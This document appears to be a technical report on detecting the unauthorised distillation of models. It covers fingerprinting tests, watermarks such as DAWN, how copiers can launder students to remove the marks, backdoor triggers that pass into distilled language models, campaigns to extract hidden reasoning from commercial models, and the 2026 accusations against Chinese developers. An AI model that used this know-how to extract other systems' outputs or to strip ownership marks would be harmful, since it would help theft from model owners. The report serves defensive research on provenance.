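### Conferrable adversarial examples

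Adversarial examples, the slightly altered inputs that dishonest owners can use for false claims, often fool independent models too. In *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019) looked for examples that fool a model and its students but not independent models. Such examples may exist because students learn the teacher's mistakes, while independent models learn from the true labels.

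To find them, the owner trains 18 students on the model's answers and 18 independent models on true labels, all with the same architecture. For an altered image $x$ and a wrong class $t$, let $P_S$ be the share of students that answer $t$ and $P_R$ the share of independent models that do. The image's score is

$$\text{Confer}(x,t) = P_S(x,t)\,\bigl(1-P_R(x,t)\bigr).$$

An image that fools 90 percent of the students and 20 percent of the independent models scores $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. The owner alters images to raise this score and keeps those that reach 0.95. With 18 models of each kind, an image reaches 0.95 only if it fools every student and no independent model. The owner later sends these images to a suspect model and counts the matching answers. This test takes about 100 queries and needs only top labels.

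The test separated students from independent models much less clearly when the owner had not used those models to make the images. With the smallest alterations tested, new students matched 85 percent of the answers and new independent models matched 42 percent. Random guessing would give 10 percent. Lukas and colleagues suggest that independent models matched so often because a network that misclassifies a cat will usually call it a dog rather than a truck, and because models trained on the same data tend to have the same weaknesses. Independent models trained on a different image collection matched fewer answers.

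Even so, the test perfectly separated ten new students from ten new independent models on CIFAR-10, with an AUC of 1.0. IPGuard, an earlier fingerprint based on images near the decision boundary, reached 0.63. Ten independent models are too few to show that false positives are rare, because a test with a 26 percent false-positive rate would still flag none of them about one time in twenty.

The fingerprint also survived distillation into different architectures. The owner's model was a ResNet20 with 89.3 percent accuracy. DenseNet and VGG students were 90.1 to 90.9 percent accurate and still matched enough answers for the owner to identify them. Two methods removed the fingerprint without making the student less accurate than the teacher. One trained the student on perturbed images. The other took a student pretrained on other images and trained it on the teacher's answers to CIFAR-10 images.

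This test has a better control than dataset inference because it compares the suspect with independent models trained on the owner's training images. A high match rate could show that the suspect learned from the owner's model's answers and not just from the same data. An independent expert should train the comparison models, because a dishonest owner could keep images that fool any model.

### Choosing a teacher from a list

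Some tests compare several possible teachers and pick the one that fits best. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs the student's weights but only API access to the candidate teachers. The test uses the weights to train a generator that makes images the student classifies confidently. It then sends these images to every candidate and chooses the one whose output probabilities are closest to the student's.

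On CIFAR-10, the candidates were four networks with different architectures. Each was distilled into students of all four architectures, using three methods. With 100 generated images, the test identified the right teacher 87 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. On ImageNet, with three candidates, it was right 75 percent of the time. A second measure, which compares the outputs for all the images together, was right 89 percent of the time on CIFAR-10 and 79 percent on ImageNet. The paper does not give separate results for students whose architecture differed from the teacher's.

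A student's architecture can distort the test's result when the teacher had little influence. If the teacher's probabilities received less than half the weight in training, a student could resemble an independent model with the same architecture as much as it resembled its teacher, or more.

The same method identified the teachers of ten public image generators from among three candidates. The researchers compared the pictures that each candidate and the student made from the same random noise with an empty prompt. Comparing one picture from each identified the right teacher 89 percent of the time, and comparing 50 always did. Some of these students had trained on empty prompts, which makes the comparison unusually easy.

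A test that always selects a teacher from a list gives a wrong answer when the real teacher is missing or the suspect model had none. Shi and colleagues therefore also tried a yes-or-no version on 30 pairs of generators, ten of which were true teacher–student pairs. It was right for 86 percent of pairs with 50 pictures and 80 percent with 100, compared with 67 percent for answering "no" every time.

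*Who Taught You That?*, by Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), describes a way to infer which language model taught a student, using only the student's text and a list of candidate teachers. They found that shared word sequences were unreliable evidence, but that students did pick up their teachers' sentence patterns, such as a preference for certain orders of nouns, verbs and adjectives. Such a test could direct an investigation towards one candidate, but it could not show that the list contains the real teacher.

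### Comparing a model with its earlier version

A student that learned from a teacher should give more probability to the teacher's text than it did before. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, test for this with an earlier model from the same family. If $\ell_S$ is the suspect's average loss per token on a teacher's answer and $\ell_R$ the earlier model's loss on the same answer, the teacher's score is

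$$f = \ell_R - \ell_S.$$

A suspect model might have a loss of 0.6 on teacher A's answers and 0.5 on teacher B's. The loss on B's answers may be lower only because they are easier to predict. If the earlier model's losses were 0.9 and 0.6, the suspect improved by 0.3 on A's answers and only 0.1 on B's, which suggests that A was its teacher.

The paper describes this as black-box access, but the verifier needs the probabilities that the suspect model and its earlier version assign to supplied text, which many commercial APIs do not provide. A student trained from random weights also has no earlier version to compare it with, so the test suits fine-tuned students better than the new networks used to remove ownership marks.

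Rawat and colleagues trained 24 students from four small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, using answers from Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-8B or GPT-OSS-120B. Most students came from a different family than their teacher. The researchers tested the score on the 19 students that improved, using four candidate teachers, and it identified the right teacher for all 19. The suspect's loss alone, without the earlier model, identified the right teacher for 29 percent of the Llama teacher's students and none of the others.

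The test also identified DeepSeek-R1, out of ten candidates, as the teacher of all seven public models known to have learned from its outputs. When the researchers used only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, without its written reasoning, the test didn't identify it as the teacher of any of them. Many companies hide their models' full reasoning, so an outside investigator can't use it in the test, though the model's owner can.

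The lowest p-value, $4 \times 10^{-121}$, is $0.25^{200}$, the probability that a random choice among four candidates would be right for all 200 prompts. It shows that the ranking for one student was consistent across prompts. It does not measure the risk of a false accusation, which depends on how often models that are not copies produce the same ranking.

Rawat and colleagues name a candidate as the teacher only if its score exceeds the second-best score by a set margin on two sets of prompts. To measure the false accusations in the table, they removed the real teacher from the list and counted how often the test named another candidate. They set the margin using other students, first including some with the same teacher and then using only students of other teachers.

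| Real teacher | Students detected | False accusations, familiar teacher | False accusations, new teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 of 7 | 0 of 7 | not tested |

With new teachers, the test identified the wrong candidate for 5 of 19 students, or 26 percent. All 19 had learned from a teacher, so the table does not show how often the test would wrongly flag a model trained without distillation.

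Another test relies on the unusual typographic characters that OpenAI's o1 and o3 models often write. It checks whether the suspect model predicts o1's answers better when they contain those characters than when plain codes replace them. All four models distilled from o1 showed a clear effect, but so did three of nine models that Rawat and colleagues did not expect to have learned from o1. The effect was smaller in those three, and the researchers treat the test as a clue, not proof.

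*Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) makes a similar comparison when the teacher is already known. It attributes parts of a student's reasoning to the teacher if the teacher assigns them a much higher probability than the student did before distillation. This could help show which abilities the student acquired from the teacher, but the method assumes that the student was distilled from that teacher, which an owner would have to prove.

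### Testing a suspect through its answers

Huang and colleagues use separate tests for modified and distilled models. The test for modified copies, AttnPrint, requires access to the suspect model's internal activations. It measures how strongly words in the prompt attend to parts of an image in each layer, then removes the fine detail that later modifications tend to disturb. It reached an AUC of 0.99 and detected 96 percent of modified copies at a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

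DistillTrace, the test for distilled models, needs only text from the suspect. The owner runs this text through the candidate teacher, which assigns a probability $p$ to each token, and averages the log-odds $\log(p/(1-p))$ to get a score $L$. To allow for easy questions, the owner also scores the answers of independent reference models. For question $i$, the difference is

$$\Delta_i = L(\text{suspect's answer}) - \text{average } L(\text{reference answers}).$$

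If the teacher's score is 2.2 for the suspect's answer and averages 1.5 for the reference answers, the difference is 0.7. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test then uses the signs of these differences and the order of their sizes to check whether they tend to be positive.

The 64 students came from four teachers, four small models and four datasets, and many had a different architecture from their teacher. With 200 questions and four reference models, the AUC was 0.85. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the test detected 21 of the 64 students (33 percent). Changing the system prompt lowered the detection rate to 12 percent, and changing how the model samples its words lowered it to 10 percent. Huang and colleagues don't report separate results for cross-architecture students.

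The questions would cost about $0.57 at commercial prices, so screening many suspects is cheap. As with the gradient test for watermarked text, the questions must resemble those used in distillation. A positive result would show that the suspect's answers fit the candidate teacher better than the chosen reference models' answers do, so a suspect that shares data or an ancestor with the teacher could also test positive.

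### Innocent causes of similarity

The split-dataset experiment shows how much an independently trained model can look like a copy because of shared training data. Developers working on the same problem often use the same public datasets. Reference models trained on the same data, as in the test by Lukas and colleagues, are the best safeguard, but an owner may not know what data the suspect model's developer used.

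A common ancestor has a similar effect. Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B come from different developers, but both were built on the Qwen3-8B language model. HuRef gave this pair a similarity of 0.97 out of 1, and three fingerprints that use only the models' answers gave between 0.96 and 0.999. AttnPrint gave 0.65. An owner should therefore include other descendants of the same ancestor among the reference models.

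As with watermarked text, a developer may also have collected the teacher's answers from public sources without querying it. In one test by Rawat and colleagues, 32 answers were enough to identify the teacher of a small student, so a recognisable teacher is not evidence of large-scale copying. The test does not show that 32 answers would be detectable in a large training collection, because they were everything this student had learned since the earlier version.

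A teacher may have learned from another candidate. When Rawat and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, for which they had no suitable earlier version, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked highest as possible teachers. But in other tests, DeepSeek-R1 showed signs of having learned from OpenAI's o1, so the similarity could have come from o1, either directly or through DeepSeek-R1. They consider the result highly uncertain. They also leave open which model the test would identify as the teacher if one wrote the training text and another rewrote it.

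### How many accusations would be wrong

Even an accurate test can produce mostly false accusations if few suspects are copies. Suppose an owner screens 1,000 models, of which 10 are copies, with a test that detects 80 percent of copies and wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent models. The test would flag 8 copies and about 10 of the 990 innocent models, so fewer than half of the flagged models would be copies.

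In general, if $\pi$ is the share of copies among the suspects, $d$ the detection rate and $a$ the false-positive rate, the probability that a flagged model is a copy is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)a}.$$

In the example, the probability that a flagged model is a copy is 45 percent. With DistillTrace's detection rate of 33 percent, the owner would flag about 3 copies and the same 10 innocent models, and the probability would fall to 25 percent. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.1 percent while still detecting 80 percent of copies would raise the probability to 89 percent.

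To conclude with 95 percent confidence that a test's false-alarm rate is below 0.1 percent, an owner would have to test about 3,000 innocent models without a single false alarm. The comparisons behind conferrable examples and the earlier-version test used ten and nineteen models, respectively. Adding a second test helps less if common data or a common ancestor would cause false alarms in both.

The same result is stronger evidence if the owner already has a reason to suspect one model, such as unusual queries from a customer account or a former employee who had access to the weights. If that reason alone makes copying as likely as not, a positive result from the test in the example raises the probability to 99 percent. The 1 percent false-positive rate must also hold for innocent models with data and ancestors similar to the suspect's.

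Szyller and colleagues expect owners to test a suspect model through its API first, to decide whether a lawsuit is worth the cost. A false positive at that stage could be expensive for both the owner and the accused developer. If a court then orders the developer to hand over the weights and training records, the owner can search the training data directly for the teacher's outputs.

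## Stolen weights compared with API access

Someone copying a model may have its weights or may only be able to query it through an API. Szyller and Asokan treat these as separate attacks. Someone who breaks into a device or bribes an employee can get an identical copy of the model, while an API customer has to train a student model. The person with the weights already has a working model, so they can choose not to distil it.

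### What each copier can see and do

| | With the weights | Through an API |
|---|---|---|
| Number of queries | As many as the copier's hardware can run | As many as the copier can afford and the provider allows |
| Visible outputs | Full probabilities, internal activations and gradients | Labels or text, sometimes with probabilities |
| Choice of inputs | Any input | Any input the provider accepts |
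| Monitoring | None by the owner | The provider can record every query |
| Main costs | Computing time | Query fees and computing time for the student |
| Marks present | Marks in the weights | Marks in the weights and marks added to the answers |

Lukas and colleagues point out that someone with the weights can also use any attack that needs only an API. The data available to the copier can matter as much as the type of access. When Lukas and colleagues trained students on unrelated photographs, the CIFAR-10 students kept almost all the marks, and no ImageNet student became accurate.

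According to *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), some language-model APIs return only text or the probabilities of the most likely tokens, although outsiders can estimate the missing values. An API that returns every probability gives a copier all that logit distillation needs, even at high temperatures. If $p_i$ is the ordinary probability of class $i$, the softened one is

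$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

For the picture of a BMW, this gives the same softened probabilities as the raw scores. But if the API rounds probabilities to the nearest tenth of a percent, the 0.03 percent for "carrot" becomes zero, and softening cannot restore it.

Someone with the weights can use gradients to help train a generator of artificial queries. But the weights do not necessarily reveal the mark. Te Lintelo and colleagues hid a text watermark in three experts of a mixture-of-experts model and ranked the candidate experts by three signs of tampering. No marked expert ranked higher than 17th of 104 in OLMoE or 26th of 169 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The researchers concede that a thief who also had the unmarked original could find the marked experts by comparing weights.

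### Marks that a thief can leave behind

A thief who runs the weights with ordinary sampling software gets text without a sampling watermark, such as a green list or SynthID-Text, so a student trained on that text can't learn the watermark. This is why te Lintelo and colleagues list the green-list watermark as not surviving distillation. Sander and colleagues did detect it in students, but those students had learned from text that the watermarking software produced.

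A sampling watermark in a student can help an investigator, because the student probably learned it from text that the owner's service generated, obtained either through the API or from the web. The absence of the watermark is weaker evidence of stolen weights, because the watermark may have faded.

### DAWN step by step

DAWN is a mark for classifiers that exists only in the provider's serving software. Szyller, Marchal and colleagues (2019), in *DAWN*, designed it because they doubted that providers could reliably detect or block extraction. Existing detectors could recognise artificial queries but missed copiers who sent natural photographs. DAWN lets the copying go ahead and marks the student:

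1. The provider chooses a secret key and a rate $r$, the share of answers to alter.
2. For each query, the software computes a 256-bit number from the key and the input. The number looks random but is always the same for the same input. If the first 128 bits, read as a number $h$, satisfy $h < r \cdot 2^{128}$, the software alters the answer.
3. The other 128 bits determine how the software shuffles the highest class probabilities, so that the customer receives a wrong class.
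4. The provider stores each customer's altered answers and publishes a timestamped cryptographic commitment to them and to the model.
5. A customer who trains a student on all the answers trains it on the wrong ones too.
6. To test a suspect model, a trusted judge sends it one customer's stored queries. In the experiments, the claim succeeds if more than half of the wrong answers match.

Customers send different queries, so each has a different trigger set, and if a student model matches one of these sets, the provider can identify the account. If several accounts pool their answers, the student should match each account's smaller set. Szyller and colleagues calculate that, for a model with 256 classes, a provider could allow for 35 such accounts and still lose less than one point of accuracy.

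The share of answers the provider has to alter depends on how many queries a copier needs. The researchers assumed a million customers and wanted a chance of at most $2^{-64}$ that an innocent model would match any customer's set of triggers. This requires 109 triggers for ten classes and 27 for 256 classes. If a copier needs 100,000 queries, the provider has to alter 0.109 percent of answers for ten classes or 0.027 percent for 256.

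The calculation assumes that an innocent model outputs every class equally often. But DAWN shuffles the classes that the protected model ranks as most likely, and an innocent model's mistakes may fall among the same classes. The true false-positive rate could therefore be higher.

Szyller and colleagues tested DAWN on three large image classifiers. They queried each with 100,000 ImageNet photographs and fine-tuned a pretrained student network on the answers. They then used another 100,000 photographs to distil that student into a second one.

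| Task | Accuracy of teacher / first student | First student's trigger accuracy | Second student's accuracy | Second student's trigger accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 98.4% / 97.7% | 100% | 97.3% | 17.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.7% / 88.4% | 100% | 84.9% | 11.9% |
| Caltech-256 | 74.6% / 72.0% | 93.5% | 71.0% | 9.7% |

The paper elsewhere gives 72.5 percent for the first traffic-sign student, which would also pass the test. Students of three smaller classifiers also kept the mark, but they were 20 to 30 points less accurate than their teachers.

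The second distillation launders the model, because the copier now holds the marked model and nobody alters its answers. Two of the three students from this second distillation stay within five percentage points of the original teacher's accuracy, and all three fail DAWN's watermark test. Szyller and colleagues accept that DAWN cannot stop a copier with unlimited natural images, but they expect it to work better where such data are scarce, as in medicine.

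The 50 percent threshold may hide some remaining evidence. The second traffic-sign student matched about nine of roughly 50 triggers. An unrelated model that chose evenly among the 43 classes would do this about twice in a million trials. Such a match could support an existing suspicion against one customer, but a provider who searched a million accounts would expect about two by chance.

*DynaMarks* (2022) identifies another weakness. A copier can send several nearly identical images and notice that only one gets an odd answer. DAWN's design includes a safeguard against this, which computes the secret number from the model's internal features instead of the raw pixels so that similar images get the same treatment. On MNIST, it kept the decision consistent for at least 85 percent of the triggers when the changes were small. Szyller and colleagues left this safeguard out of their extraction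 experiments. Lukas and colleagues attacked a version that did recognise similar images, and they still removed the mark by averaging the answers to several variations of each image.

### Data and computing costs for image classifiers

In the 2021 benchmark, a successful CIFAR-10 student needed about 20,000 unlabelled images (40 percent of the training set) if it started from random weights and about 5,000 (10 percent) if it started from a public pretrained network. On ImageNet, both kinds of student needed at least 500,000 images (39 percent), and the pretrained start did not reduce the amount of data required.

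Starting from a pretrained network still reduced the computing time. Training an ImageNet model from scratch took about 100 hours on one Tesla P100, a graphics processor from 2016, and cost $43 at cloud prices of the time. Distilling into a pretrained network took 23 hours and cost about $10. On CIFAR-10, training from scratch took one hour, and using a pretrained network took about 40 percent of that. Lukas and colleagues concluded that computing costs would deter hardly anyone. These figures are now outdated, and they exclude API fees.

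DAWN also works less well when the copier makes few queries. If the provider alters 0.109 percent of answers, a CIFAR-10 copier who needs only 5,000 queries receives about five triggers. An innocent model would match all five about once in 100,000 trials, so if it were checked against the trigger sets of a million customers, it would match about ten by accident. To give this copier 109 triggers, the provider would have to alter 2.2 percent of all answers, including those to honest customers.

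### What it costs to distil a language model

Te Lintelo and colleagues describe their distillation runs in enough detail to estimate the cost. Each teacher's 40,000 passages contained about 20.5 million tokens, and each passage continued a 50-token opening. They trained the eight-billion-parameter student on this text for three passes, adjusting only a small set of added weights.

A common estimate for ordinary training is six arithmetic operations per parameter and token, which gives

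$$6 \times 8\times10^{9} \times 3 \times 20.5\times10^{6} \approx 3\times10^{18}.$$

A processor that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would need about two hours. For someone with OLMoE's weights, generating the text would add less than 2 percent to the arithmetic, because the model uses only 1.3 billion parameters per token.

An API customer would have to buy the text. *DuoCook* (2026), a benchmark that tests models on a cooking game, lists October 2026 prices for several commercial models. At those prices, the same amount of text would cost:

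| Model | Price per million input / output tokens | Cost of 40,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $1,044 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $5 / $25 | $522 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | $1.25 / $4.25 | $90 |

Models that reason before answering would cost more, because *DuoCook* counts reasoning tokens as output. If GPT-6 Astra used 5,000 reasoning tokens per answer, the bill would rise by $10,000, even though the customer might never see the reasoning.

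These sums would pay for limited training of a student that is already pretrained, but not for a full copy of a frontier model. Developers often use about 20 tokens per parameter as a minimum for training a language model from random weights. For eight billion parameters, that is 160 billion tokens, which would cost about $4 million at Claude Opus 5's output price. A launderer can avoid most of this cost by starting from a public model, which contains none of the owner's weights.

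Distillation may appeal most to developers who cannot afford to train a frontier model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. It also examines whether such companies can keep up through distillation and other means.

### Full probabilities and the risk of inheriting a trigger

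Full probabilities give the student more information per query, but they can also expose it to traces of a trigger. When Hu and colleagues trained CIFAR-100 image classifiers on the teacher's top labels alone, the students were far less accurate than those trained on full probabilities, but also harder to detect.

The benefit is less clear for language models. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, full probabilities passed on far more of the backdoors than sampled text did, yet they did not improve average benchmark scores:

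| Benchmark and training prompts | Trained on sampled text | Trained on full probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, Dolly questions | 31.1% | 31.1% |
| GPQA, number lists | 29.4% | 28.2% |
| ARC-Challenge, Dolly questions | 75.9% | 75.2% |
| ARC-Challenge, number lists | 75.1% | 74.7% |

The small differences could be noise, and the experiment measured only how well knowledge of two benchmarks passed to four small students, so it doesn't show that sampled text works as well as full probabilities for copying a model's abilities in general. But it means that a launderer of a language model may be able to ignore the probabilities with little loss of performance. An owner therefore cannot rely on a mark that reaches students only through full probabilities.

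Sampling many answers to each question would narrow the gap between the two methods, because the frequencies of the sampled tokens approach the teacher's probabilities. A copier who did this would probably also pick up more of the trigger. Someone with the weights needs only computing time to generate the extra answers, whereas an API customer pays for each one.

### When someone with the weights would distil

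Altering the marked model usually takes fewer resources than distilling it into a new one. In the 2021 benchmark, alterations needed much less time and data. Every mark stored in the weights, except the entangled mark on ImageNet, was removed by at least one alteration that kept the model accurate. Yang et al. and Poursiami et al. found that ordinary fine-tuning often fails to remove marks, but the benchmark included many other methods.

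No single alteration worked against every mark. For example, only a method designed against marks of its kind removed the mark of Uchida and colleagues. A thief who does not know which mark the model carries may have to try several methods, and cannot check whether they worked without the owner's key. A student model that starts from unrelated weights carries no weight-based marks, but it may still inherit a trigger-based one.

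Te Lintelo and colleagues compared alteration with distillation on the same language models:

| What the thief does | OLMoE texts flagged | DeepSeek-V2-Lite texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the model unchanged | 95.3% | 91.6% |
| Fine-tunes it for 1,000 steps | 60.4% | 65.5% |
| Distils it into Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 79.2% | 81.1% |
| Has another model rewrite its text | 34.9% | 57.0% |

Fine-tuning weakened the secret-expert mark more than distillation did. It also weakened two other text marks stored in the weights, to between 17 and 39 percent. An owner who could collect many texts from a fine-tuned copy would still have clear evidence of the secret-expert mark.

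Szyller and colleagues found a smaller difference between the two approaches when they fine-tuned the first DAWN students instead of distilling them again. Trigger accuracy in the three large models fell to between 8 and 23 percent, and the models' accuracy was within 0.2 points of the second students'.

A thief may still want a new network for other reasons. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out that distillation helps smaller models match earlier, larger ones at a lower running cost. A new network also hides the weight similarity that revealed altered copies in tests by Huang and colleagues.

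### Which robustness claims apply

If a mark is in the weights the API uses and survives everything a thief can do with them, it also survives extraction through the API. But a mark that survives extraction may not survive theft, because a thief, unlike an API customer, can alter the teacher or turn off the provider's software.

| Mark | Extraction through an API | Laundering of stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
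| Weight-based marks | A student with unrelated weights does not inherit them | The same, though the owner can read them if the thief keeps the original weights |
| Entangled and class-feature marks | Tests with students support some survival | The same tests apply, but the thief can also alter the teacher |
| DAWN | Survives the first distillation in the published tests | Absent from the weights |
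| Cosine mark | Needs an API that returns probabilities | The thief can probably skip the formula that adds it |
| Sampling watermarks | Students can learn them from marked text | Absent if the thief uses other sampling software |
| Text mark in secret experts | Should apply if the API runs the marked weights | Survived in two tested students |

How far a test's result applies also depends on its queries. Jia and colleagues designed their entangled mark to survive extraction, but they trained the students on the teacher's own training inputs, which few API customers have. The students of Bansal and colleagues and the GuardVLA student began as copies of the marked weights. An API customer could not train a student this way, and a thief who wanted to remove the mark would have little reason to.

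## Reports of distillation from deployed models

Since early 2026, American AI companies and the US government have publicly accused developers, most of them Chinese, of distilling commercial language models without permission. These accusations concern extraction through APIs, and they rest mainly on records of who queried the model. Different kinds of evidence would support different parts of such a claim:

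| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Account records | Who queried the teacher, when and with what prompts | Whether the answers went into a particular student |
| Papers, patents and company documents | Which teacher and student a team used | Whether the company's commercial models learned the same way |
| Admissions | That a developer trained on the teacher's answers | How much the student gained from them |
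| Similar behaviour | That a model resembles the teacher more than other models do | Whether shared data or a common ancestor is the reason |
| A verified mark | That a model learned from marked answers | Whether the developer took them from the API or from public sources |

### Account records

Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in its post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026). Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says the developers used resellers that run large networks of accounts and replace any that Anthropic bans.

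| Developer | Exchanges | Abilities sought | Grounds for naming it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, censorship-safe versions of political questions | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, metadata that led to individual researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, programming, data analysis, computer vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
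| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

Metadata here means the technical information that accompanies a request. Anthropic also compared IP addresses and says that, in some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It says it is highly confident in all three attributions, but the post contains no records that outsiders could check.

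Anthropic recognised the campaigns by patterns across many requests. A prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst looks harmless on its own, but hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of such prompts tens of thousands of times. DeepSeek's accounts also asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which yields worked examples for training a student model to reason.

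These patterns are good evidence of organised data collection, but weaker evidence of how much of the material was used to train a student model. One reseller managed more than 20,000 accounts and mixed distillation traffic with other customers' requests, and Anthropic does not explain how it separated the two in its counts. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. That fits a company collecting training data from the best available teacher, though ordinary customers switch to new models too.

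Even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are almost four times the number of passages that te Lintelo and colleagues used to train each student, so if the companies trained on the answers, the amounts were large enough to matter.

Later counts were higher. According to Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, Anthropic wrote to two US senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. In its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, from more than 3,500 accounts, according to the US radio station WDEZ.

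The two periods overlap, so adding the counts would be wrong. The average number of exchanges per account also differs, at about 1,150 in the letter and 43,000 in the September report. Anthropic may have found a different group of accounts or changed how it counts.

Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed live conversations from their own customers to Claude and trained on the replies. Such queries are harder to recognise because real users wrote them. The companies could have shown the replies to their customers without training on them, and Anthropic could not rule that out from its account records alone.

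Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes similar attempts to copy Gemini's abilities by private companies and researchers around the world, but doesn't name them. One campaign used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, which Google normally shows only in summary. Google inferred from the range of questions that somebody wanted to reproduce this reasoning in languages other than English. Google says it recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning, so the report doesn't show that anyone made a working copy.

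In a February 2026 memo quoted by the technology news site TechInformed, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models. OpenAI also accused users linked to Moonshot of trying to extract its models' reasoning, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026).

### The US advisory and China's reply

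On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint cybersecurity advisory. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy.

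The agencies also name which teacher model each student model was trained on, which Anthropic did not do in February. They say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, and Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o. They support these pairings by listing models and abilities rather than account records or test results. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, objects that the agencies gave no evidence.

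According to the agencies, DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But their list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. R1 came out in early 2025. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, which might explain some of the entries, but the agencies do not distinguish between versions. Even if the list is wrong, the accusation could still be true, but its details are hard to rely on without the underlying records.

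The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. API fees alone would probably add little to that figure, since 150,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each would cost about $19,000 at Claude Opus 5's October 2026 price. The agencies may be counting many more queries to other companies' models, or what DeepSeek would have had to spend to produce comparable data itself.

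The agencies report that MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and review its own software, so some of its 13 million exchanges may have been ordinary programming rather than distillation. The agencies' list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to download. A developer can distil that model without an API account, and OpenAI would have no record of the queries.

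The advisory recommends that American companies subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers, which would make the answers less useful for training. According to the agencies, Chinese companies already check the quality of the answers they collect in order to detect countermeasures. These checks might also catch some of the wrong answers that DAWN uses as triggers.

China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the accusations had "neither a factual nor a legal basis", according to the translation in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). The ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique that developers worldwide use, and said American companies' research reports disclose extensive distillation of Chinese models. It also objected to the geographic restrictions in American user agreements and threatened countermeasures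 if the US acts against Chinese companies.

In an earlier statement, published on 27 July, MOFCOM offered the more specific defence that some Chinese models had appeared very soon after the American models they supposedly copied. A short gap does leave less time to collect answers and train on them, but a developer can add a new teacher's answers late in training. If Anthropic is right that MiniMax switched within 24 hours, that also suggests copiers can react quickly.

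CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that in its July statement the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but also called distillation widespread in both countries. Both can be true if Chinese companies distil only models whose owners allow it. The ministry's general defence of distillation is therefore not an admission by any of the six companies, and it does not address the complaint about fraudulent accounts.

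### Papers, patents and admissions

Some Chinese researchers have openly described training models on answers from American models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters article from November, draws on more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with GPT-4o mini. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

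In April 2025, Alibaba researchers reported using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the material, then trained smaller Qwen models on it. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan described training a small model on GPT-4o's plans for coordinating AI agents.

These papers are better evidence of the link between teacher and student than account records are, because the people who trained the students name both models. But the papers describe research projects and do not establish how Alibaba trained its main commercial models. The Shanghai project used 10,750 examples, far fewer than the millions of exchanges in Anthropic's accusations. The government documents encourage distillation in manufacturing and other industries but do not tell companies to distil American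 models.

Industry insiders have also spoken to Reuters anonymously. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to teams with little computing power because an American model can answer a difficult question once and the team can reuse the answer in training. According to Constantin, a person familiar with Moonshot said that safeguards against distillation had slowed the company's work, and Reuters reported that Moonshot had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. If accurate, this is close to an admission, but readers cannot judge how much the person knew. Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters.

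### How much distillation explains

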